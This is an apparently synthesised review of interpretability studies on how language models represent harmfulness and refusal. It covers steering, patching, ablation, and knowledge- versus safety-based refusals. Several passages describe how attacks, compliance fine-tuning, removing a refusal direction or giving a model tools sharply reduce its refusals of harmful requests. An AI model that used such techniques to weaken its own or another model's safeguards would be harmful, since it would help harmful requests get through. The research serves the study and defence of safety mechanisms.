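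Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but added the refusal direction to the whole input, including the question and the formatting tokens. This makes the comparison uneven, because a strong push towards "No" at the end of the prompt could hide a change in how the model judged the request. They used the whole input because the refusal direction had almost no effect in Qwen2 when they added it only to the earlier tokens. That restricted test is the fairer comparison, and it also favours separate signals, since the harmfulness direction changed the judgement of harm at those tokens and the refusal direction did not. However, a direction computed at a formatting token might have no effect earlier in the prompt, regardless of what it represents.

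Zhao and colleagues also adapted the question to each model, because the smaller models sometimes ignored it and responded to the original request. The pattern held for questions about wrongdoing and ethical standards, and for Llama-3 with its own wording. But choosing a wording for each model leaves some room to favour wordings that separate the directions cleanly. The experiments also lacked a comparison with random vectors of the same length. Zhao and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof. They accept that the two concepts could be interleaved in other ways, and that the result may not extend to models larger than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter ones they tested.

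### Many kinds of harm and one kind of refusal

The harmfulness direction varies with the type of harm, so treating it as a single direction is a simplification. Zhao and colleagues repeated the procedure on a dataset that sorts harmful requests by risk, with categories such as physical harm, illegal activity and adult content. They computed a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction for each category, then compared each with the same kind of direction for the other categories. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other harmfulness directions, while the refusal direction for that category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions.

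Steering gave a similar picture. Using requests about hate, harassment and violence in the reply-inversion task, they subtracted harmfulness directions from various categories and counted how often the answer became "No":

| Source of the harmfulness direction | Answers of "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

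These results are consistent with a model representing different kinds of harm in partly different ways and then turning them into a common refusal. However, requests about political campaigning differ from requests about violence in topic as well as in the kind of harm, and a difference of means at the last token of the request would capture both differences. The contrast was also weaker in Llama-2, whose harmfulness directions were more similar across categories than those of the two newer models.

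### Harmfulness after refusal has failed

If harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, a model could lose one and keep the other. Zhao and colleagues studied harmful requests that got past the models' safety training through three kinds of attack. The refusal score generally turned negative, as expected for requests the model answers, but the harmfulness score stayed high in some cases. Under one kind of attack, however, some requests also received negative harmfulness scores, so an attack can succeed by changing how the model represents the request as well as by suppressing refusal.

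Further training that made the models comply with harmful requests barely changed their harmfulness scores, so Zhao and colleagues proposed using the scores to detect harmful requests.

In the same experiment, the further training led the models to answer both the harmful and the harmless requests in the comparison, so the difference of means between them no longer contrasted refused requests with answered ones. Yet when Zhao and colleagues computed this difference at the post-instruction token and added it to the activations for harmless requests, it still caused many refusals, though slightly fewer with more training. The activations at that token therefore encode more than what the model is about to do. One explanation is that the retrained model still computes something like its old refusal signal, but later steps no longer use it.

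### Different concepts or different tokens

Zhao and colleagues computed both directions mainly from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. The harmfulness direction is the contrast between these two groups at the instruction token, and the refusal direction is nearly the same contrast a few tokens later. The cosine of about 0.1 between the directions may therefore reflect the difference in token position.

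Directions taken from the same token look much more alike. For example, Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 in GPT-OSS-20B, though overlapping groups of prompts probably inflated it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) studies eight open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using groups that overlap less. It computes a harm direction from harmful and benign requests, and a refusal direction by comparing the harmful requests that the model refused with those it carried out. Both directions come from the last position before the reply.

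The cosines between the harm and refusal directions were 0.76 to 0.97 of the maximum that noise in the estimates would allow. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest values, and the two directions were close to collinear in the other models. On this measure, the representations of harm and refusal appear nearly identical.

The high cosines need not contradict the original finding. If activations at the last position mostly follow refusal, a contrast between harmful and benign requests will mostly pick up refusal there, because models refuse more of the harmful ones. The refusal direction may also contain some harmfulness, since the harmful requests that a model refuses are likely to be the worse ones. Either effect would raise the cosine. The high values do show that the cosine depends on where it is measured, so 0.1 can't be cited as a general fact about harmfulness and refusal. The case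 for two signals has to rest on the prompts that models handle wrongly and on the reply-inversion task.

### Checks on newer models

Reblitz-Richardson extended both parts of the argument to other models, with mixed results. In GPT-OSS-20B, the harmfulness direction at the instruction token separated harmful from harmless requests with a d-prime of 5.01, meaning that the average scores of the two groups differed by 5.01 times their typical spread. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, this would correspond to an AUROC above 0.999. The harmfulness direction had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction at a later token, close to the value for Llama-2. The low cosine therefore also appears in a newer and very different model, but it remains ambiguous because the two directions were again taken at different token positions.

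The steering results are less secure. In a version of the reply-inversion task, steering along the harm direction flipped a third of Qwen2.5-14B's replies, but the same result for Llama-3.1-8B did not hold up against random directions of matched length. In that comparison, the harm direction pushed replies towards "safe", the opposite of what a harm direction should do. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on the Qwen result, which has not been checked against random directions.

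This failure casts some doubt on the original experiments, since they also lacked random controls and one of their three models was an earlier Llama of the same size. It doesn't overturn them, because the models, prompts and steering strengths differed and the clustering results don't depend on steering. So far, though, the evidence that harmfulness directions cause changes in a model's judgement comes from a few models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the one published comparison with random directions counts against it.

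*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) reports that harmfulness and refusal-related directions were only weakly aligned in longer conversations with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. This is consistent with the original claim, but the analysis is purely correlational.

### Harmful requests that go through tools

Language models increasingly act through tools, which are functions that let them send an email, delete a file or query a database. Rodríguez and colleagues used tools to separate harmfulness from refusal in another way, which doesn't depend on finding rare errors. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark for models that use tools, and presented each in several ways. In the conversational version, the model had no tools and answered in prose. In the full tool version, it had the relevant functions and an instruction to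 use them.

All eight models refused less often in the tool version. Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate fell most, from 94 to 10 per cent, and Gemma-4-12B's fell least, from 94 to 78 per cent. Part of the drop appeared when tools were available, even if the model was told to reply in prose. A system prompt that described the model as an autonomous agent, without giving it tools, had little consistent effect.

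The activations still distinguished harmful from benign requests. A harm direction computed from conversational prompts had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91 on tool prompts, and one computed from tool prompts had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.94 on conversational prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the direction computed from tool prompts reached 0.89 on other tool prompts, although the model carried out about nine in ten of the harmful requests. Rodríguez and colleagues measured this at the last position before the reply, so harmfulness must be readable there even when the model rarely refuses. It is therefore too simple to say that the instruction token encodes harmfulness and the post-instruction token encodes only refusal.

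The harm direction changed between the conversational and tool settings, with cosines between the two directions ranging from 0.22 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B to 0.71 in GPT-OSS-20B. Noise can't explain this, because two estimates from different requests within one setting had cosines of 0.94 to 0.99. So a model can represent what seems to be the same property along quite different directions depending on the interface, and a probe can still transfer reasonably well between them. A low cosine between harmfulness and refusal therefore seems less decisive as evidence that the model represents them separately.

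Rodríguez and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind the difference. In the later layers, they picked out the neurons that contributed more to the harm direction in one setting than in the other, and disabled them by replacing their activity with its average on benign requests. In all seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, the harm signal in each setting fell more when they disabled that setting's neurons than when they disabled the other's. The same experiment with attention heads, which move information between tokens, gave no consistent result.

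To find out why models refused tool prompts less often, Rodríguez and colleagues compared tool and conversational prompts that had the same score along a common harm direction. At equal scores, the models were still less likely to refuse the tool version. Most models refused almost all the conversational requests whatever their score, but refused tool requests only above a certain score. The gap was widest among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, where refusal rates differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. Tool prompts tended to score lower on harm overall, but the shift was no larger than along typical random directions. They conclude that tools mainly change how a model converts perceived harm into refusal.

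That conclusion assumes that equal scores mean equal perceived harm. Where the harm directions for the two settings have a cosine of only 0.22, any common axis will fit at least one of them poorly. Refusals were also scored differently. For tool prompts, a program checked whether the model had called the harmful function, while for conversational prompts, another language model judged the reply. Neither problem is likely to explain a fall from 94 to 10 per cent, but both make the exact size of the threshold shift uncertain.

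## Tracing what the refusal decision reads

Models refuse most harmful requests, so if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals, something must connect them. The harmfulness signal may drive the refusal decision by itself, or the model may also use wider moral knowledge, such as whether an act is dishonest or unfair. Reblitz-Richardson tried to find out which signals the decision "reads", meaning which ones affect it when an experimenter changes them. This is a single-author preprint with an analysis plan published in advance. Its main experiment uses OLMo-3-7B because that model's developer also releases versions saved during training.

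The experiment involves four representations, each found by a difference of means:

| Representation | Groups compared | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | morally loaded and neutral texts, from three datasets | averaged over the tokens of the text |
| Harm direction | harmful and harmless requests with similar wording | instruction token |
| Refusal direction | requests the model refuses and requests it answers | post-instruction token |
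| Judgement direction | cases the model is about to approve and cases it is about to disapprove | post-instruction token |

In a typical pair of moral texts, a driver either stops to help a fallen cyclist or merely slows down behind one. In a typical pair of requests, a user wants help either embezzling an employer's money or managing it honestly. The three moral datasets gave clearly different directions, so the moral subspace consists of all combinations of those directions.

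### When each representation forms

OLMo-3 acquired its moral subspace early in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. After 1,000 steps, the subspace had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with its form at the end of pretraining, and this later rose to 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example replies, then rotated the subspace by about 40 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.757). Later training left it almost unchanged.

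The refusal direction has a much weaker link to pretraining. Reblitz-Richardson computed a precursor in the pretrained model by comparing harmful with harmless requests. Its cosine with the finished model's refusal direction was 0.155, about twice the 95th percentile for random directions with matching covariance (0.070). Noise can't explain the low value, since directions computed from different halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly. Over 13 late pretraining checkpoints, the precursor settled into its final form without moving towards the later refusal direction, and the cosine between them stayed between 0.139 and 0.155.

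The preprint's comparison of 0.999 with 0.155 overstates the contrast. The first number compares the moral subspace with itself within pretraining, where the refusal precursor also became stable. Across fine-tuning, the comparable numbers are 0.757 for the moral subspace and 0.155 for the refusal direction. That gap is still large, but some of it may come from the choice of token. The moral subspace comes from ordinary words, whereas the refusal direction comes from a formatting token that acquires most of its role when the model learns to chat.

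*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar change in another model family, Llama. The refusal directions of the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version had a very low cosine similarity, although the truth direction survived largely intact. Adding its own refusal direction to the chat model made it refuse every harmless request in the test, while adding the pretrained model's direction made it refuse only 8 per cent. But the pretrained direction made another version of Llama, which had undergone only supervised fine-tuning, refuse 85 per cent. Fine-tuning can therefore give a model a new refusal direction without making the old one useless.

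### The narrow channel before the reply

At the post-instruction token, where the refusal and judgement directions are defined, activations vary along few dimensions. The participation ratio was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B and 9.4 in GPT-OSS-20B (12.8 after rescaling). In the first three models, the ratios over the words of the prompts were much higher, from about 27 to 97. One likely reason for the difference is that the post-instruction token is the same in every prompt, so its activation varies only with what the model has carried forward from the request.

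This narrowness makes low overlap likely in advance. Moral content is readable at the words of the request, but the decision to refuse is readable at a later token that has room for only a small part of that content. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the architecture favours orthogonality between the two. The cosines between the refusal and judgement directions have a similar problem:

| Model | Cosine between refusal and judgement | 95th percentile for random directions |
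|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |

None of the three values exceeds its null, so the earlier caution about OLMo-3 applies to the other two models too. The cosines also don't show whether moral knowledge affects refusal.

Any such effect has to pass through the components that write to the post-instruction token, and OLMo-3 has many of them. The most influential attention head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the total effect that Reblitz-Richardson attributed to heads, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent. None of the ten most influential heads carried a recognisable copy of either the harm direction or the moral subspace. Inspecting individual heads therefore didn't reveal what the decision depends on, so patching was the remaining method.

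### Patching between matched requests

Reblitz-Richardson ran OLMo-3 on pairs of similarly worded requests that call for opposite moral verdicts, then used patching to replace the content that one request supplied to the decision with the content from its partner. The experiment measured how much this changed two internal scores at the post-instruction token, one along the refusal direction and one along the judgement direction.

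With the first 23 pairs, the full patch changed the refusal score by −0.0833 and the judgement score by +0.0459. Copying only the part within the three-dimensional moral subspace changed them by −0.0282 and +0.0237. The ratio R of restricted to full effect, here called the transfer coefficient, is then:

R(refusal) = 0.0282 / 0.0833 ≈ 0.34

R(judgement) = 0.0237 / 0.0459 ≈ 0.52

The moral subspace thus accounted for about a third of the patch's effect on refusal and half of its effect on judgement. Copying the harm direction alone changed the refusal score by −0.0261, nearly as much as copying the whole subspace. When Reblitz-Richardson copied the subspace without the harm direction, the score changed by only −0.0133, less than the smallest effect the experiment was designed to detect.

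The central experiment widened the moral subspace step by step. It used a new set of up to 16 directions, ordered by how much of the variation between moral and neutral texts each one captured. After adding 19 pairs to the original 23, Reblitz-Richardson obtained these coefficients:

| Moral directions copied | Judgement | Refusal, all 42 pairs (95% interval) | Refusal, first 23 pairs | Refusal, 19 new pairs |
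|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) | 0.27 | 0.20 |

A coefficient of 0.66 means that copying those 16 directions reproduces about two thirds of the full patch's effect on the judgement score, not that two thirds of the model's verdicts changed. Random directions transferred almost nothing at any step, so copying more directions doesn't by itself explain the rise for judgement.

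As the number of directions increases from 3 to 16, the coefficient for judgement rises from 0.46 to 0.66, while the one for refusal stays roughly level. The added directions therefore seem to carry moral content that affects the model's judgement but not its refusal score. The rise for judgement also serves as a control, because if both coefficients had levelled off, the added directions might have carried nothing that the model uses.

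Reblitz-Richardson summarises the pattern with one formula for *k* copied directions:

R(refusal, *k*) ≈ min(0.25, R(judgement, *k*))

On this account, refusal follows the same moral content as judgement, up to a ceiling set by harm. The formula fits the data closely, but this is weak support because a formula with an adjustable ceiling will fit almost any curve that rises and then levels off.

### How much the plateau establishes

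In the pooled data, the harm direction alone had a coefficient of 0.33, higher than the 0.24 for all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on harm rather than morality in general. But a coefficient of 0.33 leaves about two thirds of the patch's effect unexplained. The rest may come from harm that a single direction doesn't capture, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary by category, or from topics and wording that still differ within each pair. The data support the claim that refusal depends partly on harm and makes little use of the wider moral content that affects judgement, but they don't show that it depends only on harm.

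Even the difference between the two curves is uncertain. The preprint reports an interval for it only in the three-dimensional moral subspace, where the coefficient for judgement exceeded the one for refusal by 0.21 (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.39). The data are compatible with no difference, and resolving it would take about 140 pairs. Reblitz-Richardson relies instead on the plateau, because refusal's interval at 16 directions ends at 0.41, well below 0.66. But 0.66 is also an estimate, and the comparison ignores its uncertainty.

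The replication supports only the refusal curve. The 19 new pairs gave a similar shape, but they were too few to be conclusive on their own. The judgement curve came from pairs shared by all the analyses, so nobody has replicated it independently. The contrast between refusal and judgement also depends on the layer. At layer 16, which the main experiment used, the coefficients were 0.24 for refusal and 0.66 for judgement, but at layer 12 they were 0.43 and 0.53.

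The published analysis plan guards against some forms of selective reporting, but the final claim was not the original prediction. According to Reblitz-Richardson's companion methods note, which discloses each change, an analysis of 11 pairs first suggested that the refusal decision read features outside morality. With 23 pairs, this became the weaker claim that moral content transferred less to refusal than to judgement. The stepwise experiment then replaced that comparison.

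There is also a gap between the internal refusal score and the model's behaviour. In a set of requests graded by the seriousness of the user's intent, OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of those at the most serious level. The experiment shows what changes the score in a model that often complies, but it doesn't measure how many replies would change.

### Separate signals and connected signals

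Two signals can be separate even though one affects the other, as a thermostat's temperature reading controls its heating switch. To show this effect, an experimenter has to change the earlier signal and observe a change in the later one, regardless of their cosine similarity.

The OLMo-3 results fit this description. The harm direction comes from the end of the request and the refusal direction from a later token, and copying harm content between requests changes the refusal score. Refusal and moral judgement are related differently, since both respond to harm but judgement also responds to other moral content. Two decisions that share an input will tend to agree on ordinary prompts even if neither affects the other. A probe for one could therefore transfer to the other even if they are different concepts.

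Another test suggests that judgement may affect refusal after all. Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgement direction at layer 16 while OLMo-3 responded to 100 harmful requests, and refusals rose from 62 to 74. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. Removing the refusal direction had no detectable effect on the accuracy of moral judgements, so the influence appears to run only from judgement to refusal. But removing the refusal direction at layer 16 also raised refusals, to 78, when one would expect them to fall. The procedure evidently does more than delete a signal, and the preprint leaves the interpretation open.

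### Differences between model families

The other models do not all follow the pattern in OLMo-3. Reblitz-Richardson repeated the patching test on two of them:

| Model and layer | Refusal | Judgement | Harm direction alone, effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3-7B, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | not reported |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
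| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

In Llama, the moral directions carried most of the patch's effect on both refusal and judgement. The test used layer 12 because Llama's refusal is already largely determined at layer 16. The harm direction alone reached 0.59, so harm matters in Llama too but doesn't account for the full 0.85. To check whether the moral directions were just several kinds of harm, Reblitz-Richardson built a four-dimensional harm subspace. It captured 0.21 of the moral content that drove refusal, no more than the 0.24 captured by a subspace built from positive and negative sentiment.

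Erasure gives independent support for the overlap. When Reblitz-Richardson erased Llama's refusal direction, the model's accuracy on moral questions fell from 75 to 60 per cent, while erasing random directions of matched size left it at about 75. The same test had little effect on the accuracy of OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. So Llama's moral judgement depends on something in its refusal direction, which fits the patching result, although the moral test had only 48 questions.

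The difference between the model families is smaller than it appears from the headline numbers. At layer 12, the refusal coefficient was 0.10 below the judgement coefficient in OLMo-3 and 0.06 above it in Llama. The refusal coefficient itself differed more clearly, at 0.43 in OLMo-3 and 0.85 in Llama. However, layer 12 may not correspond to the same stage of processing in both models, and the researcher had some freedom in choosing it.

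The results for Qwen2.5-7B are inconclusive. The coefficient for refusal was 0.54 (interval 0.42 to 0.69), so the moral directions carried more than the single harm direction did. But the coefficient for refusal was only 0.12 below the one for judgement (interval −0.04 to 0.25), and there were only 19 pairs. Qwen could resemble Llama or fall between Llama and OLMo-3.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence is only correlational, because Reblitz-Richardson didn't run the patching test on it. No single direction controlled the model's refusals without making its output incoherent. Within the model's written reasoning, refusal had a cosine of 0.49 with harm and 0.13 with the part of the moral subspace unrelated to harm. The reasoning also affected the decision. When Reblitz-Richardson supplied reasoning that treated seven harmless requests as harmful, the model refused all seven, and it sometimes changed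 its decision in the opposite direction too. A harm signal computed from the request alone can't explain these changes.

### Whether the training recipe explains the differences

The four models differ in pretraining data, architecture and how they were taught to refuse, so any of these could explain why Llama's refusal depends on broader moral content. Du and colleagues found that Llama's refusal direction was also largely new after fine-tuning, so newness alone doesn't explain why refusal directions in other models respond only to harm.

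Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, isolated the training method more directly. They used three methods to train the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse: supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning about whether the request was safe, and preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies. The training settings were the same and the data closely matched, although preference optimisation used about 11,000 prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

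In all three models, each training method produced a refusal direction that differed from the pretrained one and from those produced by the other methods. Training with written reasoning gave the most distinctive direction each time. The training method can therefore change how a model represents refusal even when the starting model is the same.

The results also depended on the starting model. In Gemma, the three refusal directions became more alike in the middle layers, whereas in Qwen only two of them did, and in Llama the effect was weakest. After supervised fine-tuning, steering towards refusal at a strength of 10 reduced Llama's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 35.5 per cent to zero, while Gemma's stayed above 50 per cent at a strength of 20. Llama's drop resembles the finding that erasing its refusal direction harms its moral judgement. However, activations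 differ in size between models, so the same nominal strength may be a much larger change in Llama.

These results make the training recipe a plausible but unproven cause of the differences between model families. Nguyen and colleagues measured the angle of each refusal direction and the components that affect refusal, but not whether the decision depends on harm or on wider moral content. Two refusal directions could have different angles and still respond to the same input. They have released their models, so other researchers could run the patching test on the three versions of Llama. If the gap between refusal and judgement varied among those versions, the training method would be at least part of the cause. If refusal depended on broad moral content in all three, Llama's pretraining or architecture would be the more likely cause.

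## Matched comparisons of refusals made for different reasons

A language model may decline a question because the answer would be harmful or because it doesn't know the answer. Refusals for lack of knowledge depend on what the model knows, so they are a natural place to look for a link between refusal and truth. If they share a representation with safety refusals, part of the refusal signal is also present when a model honestly says it doesn't know. That would not make refusal and truth the same signal, because not knowing an answer is different from representing a statement as false.

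Most datasets can't be used to compare refusals made for different reasons. Safety prompts tend to mention weapons or fraud, while knowledge prompts mention obscure or invented people, so directions computed from them would reflect the topic as well as the reason for refusing. A fair comparison needs prompts that share a topic and wording and differ only in that reason.

### Sets of four matched prompts

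Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, built such prompts in sets of four, which they call quadruples. Each set contains a prompt that the model refuses for lack of knowledge, one that it refuses for safety, and a control for each that it answers. In one example, all four prompts ask how to find a phone number, and only the owner of the number changes:

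| Reason | The model refuses | The model answers (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | a character in a novel that doesn't exist | the Library of Congress |
| Safety | a named woman who lives in the user's building | the building's management office |

A language model wrote 600 candidate pairs of refusal prompts across 20 topic categories. Son and colleagues filtered the pairs, added two controls to each, and kept the 213 quadruples in which all six of their models refused both refusal prompts and answered both controls. Three of the models were Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The other three were copies that Son and colleagues trained further, first to decline questions beyond their knowledge and then to decline unsafe requests, because the original developers may not have trained for both kinds of refusal.

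At every layer, they computed two directions from activations at the post-instruction token:

*k* = mean(knowledge refusal − its control)

*s* = mean(safety refusal − its control)

The cosine between *k* and *s* peaked at 0.70 to 0.79 in the six models, between a quarter and halfway through each model, and stayed high afterwards. The untuned models had slightly higher values than their tuned copies, so the extra training did not create the overlap.

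### The common part and the specific remainder

Son and colleagues then asked how much of each direction is common to both. They scaled *k* and *s* to unit length and took the direction halfway between them, the bisector, as the common direction:

*m* = (*k* + *s*) / |*k* + *s*|

Each direction splits into a part along *m* and a remainder at right angles to it. At the peak layer, the common part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the specific remainder a length of 0.32 to 0.39. Both numbers follow from the cosine between *k* and *s*, here called *c*. Since |*k* + *s*|² = 2 + 2*c*,

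common part = *k*·*m* = (1 + *c*) / √(2 + 2*c*) = √((1 + *c*)/2)

specific remainder = √(1 − (1 + *c*)/2) = √((1 − *c*)/2)

For Llama-3-8B, a cosine of 0.794 gives a common part of 0.947 and a differing part of 0.321. For the tuned Gemma-2-9B, a cosine of 0.699 gives 0.922 and 0.388. The split is calculated from the cosine alone, so it adds no evidence. A common part of 0.92 can also make the directions seem more similar than they are, because even two orthogonal directions would have a common part of √(1/2), or about 0.71.

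Linear probes applied just before the reply add separate evidence. A probe separating both kinds of refusal from controls beat a version trained on shuffled labels by about 0.45 in AUROC, but a probe separating knowledge refusals from safety refusals beat its shuffled version by only about 0.11. At that point, a linear probe can easily detect whether the model will decline, but it distinguishes the two kinds of refusal much less well.

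There are three reasons to treat the high cosines with caution. First, the significance test lacks a suitable null. Son and colleagues swapped the knowledge and safety labels within quadruples, which compares the two directions with mixtures of themselves rather than with unrelated directions. This matters most for Qwen2.5-7B, because Reblitz-Richardson found that a few oversized dimensions in that model make even random directions look alike. Subtracting a matched control may cancel much of this effect, but the size of the remaining risk is unknown.

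Second, the two subtractions may share something other than refusal. Subtracting a control from a refusal prompt cancels the wording they have in common, but it keeps any difference between them, including differences that are the same for both kinds of refusal. In the phone example, both controls replace a person with an institution, and the instructions for writing controls favoured public institutions for both kinds of refusal. Part of the common direction could therefore represent the difference between a person and an institution. Son and colleagues checked for an effect of shared wording by comparing the activations before subtraction, and found that the two refusal prompts were less alike than the two controls, but this does not rule out a shared difference of that kind.

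The third problem is that most of the topics are sensitive, such as forged documents, malware and weapons. A knowledge prompt may therefore combine a nonexistent target with a request that would be objectionable if the target were real. The models may have refused some of these prompts partly on safety grounds, which would make the two directions more similar. People who reviewed 75 quadruples largely agreed with the automated checks, but they judged the text of the prompts, not why the models refused.

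The overlap also appears in other models and data. Son and colleagues found peak cosines of 0.78 in Qwen3.5-9B and 0.72 in Gemma-3-12B. On 125 matched examples they derived from XSTest, the cosine in Qwen3.5-9B was 0.76.

### Why transfer is lopsided

Probes trained on safety refusals worked well on knowledge refusals, but the reverse was not true. The table gives accuracy at the peak layer, where guessing would give 0.5:

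| Model | Knowledge probe on knowledge | Safety probe on safety | Safety probe on knowledge | Knowledge probe on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.847 | 0.589 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.962 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.580 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.962 | 0.856 | 0.859 | 0.586 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.958 | 0.805 | 0.836 | 0.580 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.947 | 0.818 | 0.841 | 0.608 |

Across the six main models, transfer from safety to knowledge was 0.80 to 0.86, and transfer in the other direction was 0.58 to 0.63. Son and colleagues conclude that safety refusals rely more on the shared component, while knowledge refusals rely more on assessing whether the question has an answer.

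The bisector can't support that conclusion, because both directions have components of the same length along it. The asymmetry must come from how the probes use the data. One likely cause is that a knowledge probe can rely on invented names, which lets it classify knowledge prompts almost perfectly but makes it fail on safety prompts, which contain none. A safety probe can't use this cue and may have to rely on something more general.

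The knowledge prompts are also easier to classify. In Llama-3-8B, the safety probe was more accurate on them than on safety prompts. It is fairer to compare each probe with the one trained on the target data. The safety probe is 0.10 less accurate than the knowledge probe on knowledge prompts, and the knowledge probe is 0.23 less accurate than the safety probe on safety prompts. This comparison reduces the gap from 0.26 in raw accuracy to 0.13. Accuracy also depends on the probe's threshold. A knowledge probe could rank safety prompts fairly well but still misclassify many of them because their scores are all shifted in one direction. AUROC would reveal this.

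### Where the reason for refusing appears

Son and colleagues propose that models "commit" to refusing and then specify the reason in later layers. In the tuned Llama model, the common direction made "sorry" and "regret" more likely and "yes" and "sure" less likely. The difference between the knowledge and safety directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

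To locate the second step, they took the knowledge-specific remainder at the last layer and measured how far each kind of refusal moved along it in earlier layers. Both stayed near zero through most of the model, then separated sharply in opposite directions near the end. The method guarantees part of this result, because the remainder of *k* is (*k* − *s*)/2 and the remainder of *s* is its opposite. The two kinds of refusal must therefore fall on opposite sides at the layer that supplies the axis. The late separation also appeared with axes from earlier layers, but the measurements did not correct for the usual growth of activations with depth. The lopsided transfer was present from early layers, which suggests some information about the reason for refusal is available well before the end.

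Adding either direction to the activations made the models refuse more control prompts. The effect was large in the tuned Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. The specific remainders seemed to change the explanation a model gave, with one leading it to mention missing information and the other safety. Son and colleagues illustrate this with a single matched pair, so the evidence is only suggestive.

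### Recognising an impossible question without refusing it

*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026), a study of unanswerable questions, seems to contradict the high cosines. Its mathematics and programming questions have no valid answer because they break a formal rule. For example, the cotangent of −540 degrees is undefined, but models sometimes answer 0.

Du and Hu tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on both subjects, which gave 22 combinations. They recorded activations before the reply, removed the 100 directions along which answerable questions varied most, and used the difference in means between impossible and answerable questions as a direction. This direction separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.939, so the models represented that a question was impossible even though they often answered it anyway. Its average cosine similarity with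 the ordinary safety-refusal direction was only 0.087.

Son and colleagues kept only prompts that every model refused, so both of their directions contrast declining with answering. Their cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 therefore suggest that a model is in a similar state whenever it is about to decline. Du and Hu instead contrast impossible questions with possible ones, regardless of how the model responds, and they found no outright refusals when they checked 50 impossible questions per combination in four models. Their cosine of 0.087 therefore suggests that noticing a reason to decline is a different state from declining.

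Some of the gap comes from the method. When the 100 axes are not removed, the average cosine rises to 0.240, and it reaches 0.781 in one combination. Du and Hu attribute most of this to shared topic and format. But the removed axes could also contain something that the two signals really share, such as how ready the model is to answer, so 0.087 may understate the link.

Du and Hu also built a direction from the model's behaviour. They subtracted the average activation for impossible questions that the model simply answered from the average for those where it pointed out the problem. This direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with recognition of the impossibility and 0.08 with safety refusal. The low second value is consistent with the explanation, even though the model does act on what it has recognised here, because "this expression is undefined" is a correct answer rather than a refusal.

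Steering experiments support this distinction. In Mistral-7B, adding or subtracting the impossibility direction changed how often the model treated questions as invalid by 33 to 44 percentage points more than a random direction did. The effect was less consistent in the other three models. Language models helped label the replies. When Du and Hu counted only outright refusals such as "I cannot", the effect was 5 points or less in 47 of the 48 comparisons they could measure.

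### A conflict that recognition does not explain

*Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, ICML 2026 workshop) compares refusing for safety with declining to answer for lack of knowledge. The model declines in both cases, so the explanation for Du and Hu's result does not clearly apply. Yet the cosine between the two directions averaged only 0.049 across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and never exceeded 0.183.

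Aaliyan then removed the safety direction. In the strongest setting, safety refusals fell from 98 to 16 per cent, while refusals for lack of knowledge went from 82 to 88 per cent, a change within the margin of error. This is better evidence of separation than the cosine, because it concerns what the model does. The reverse test was less informative because removing the knowledge direction had only a weak effect. That direction may not be the one the model uses when it declines for lack of knowledge, which would also help explain the low cosine.

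Differences between models are unlikely to explain the conflict with Son and colleagues, because both studies include Gemma-2-9B. For that model, Son and colleagues report a peak cosine of 0.71, while Aaliyan reports 0.12 at the layer that best captured safety refusal. The prompts are a more likely cause. Both halves of Son and colleagues' quadruples involve sensitive topics, which may account for much of the overlap they found. Aaliyan's knowledge questions would lack those topics if they were about ordinary facts. The next step would be to remove the safety direction while the models respond to Son and colleagues' knowledge prompts. If the models still refused, the high cosine would be weak evidence of how they decide to refuse.

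### Eleven categories of refusal

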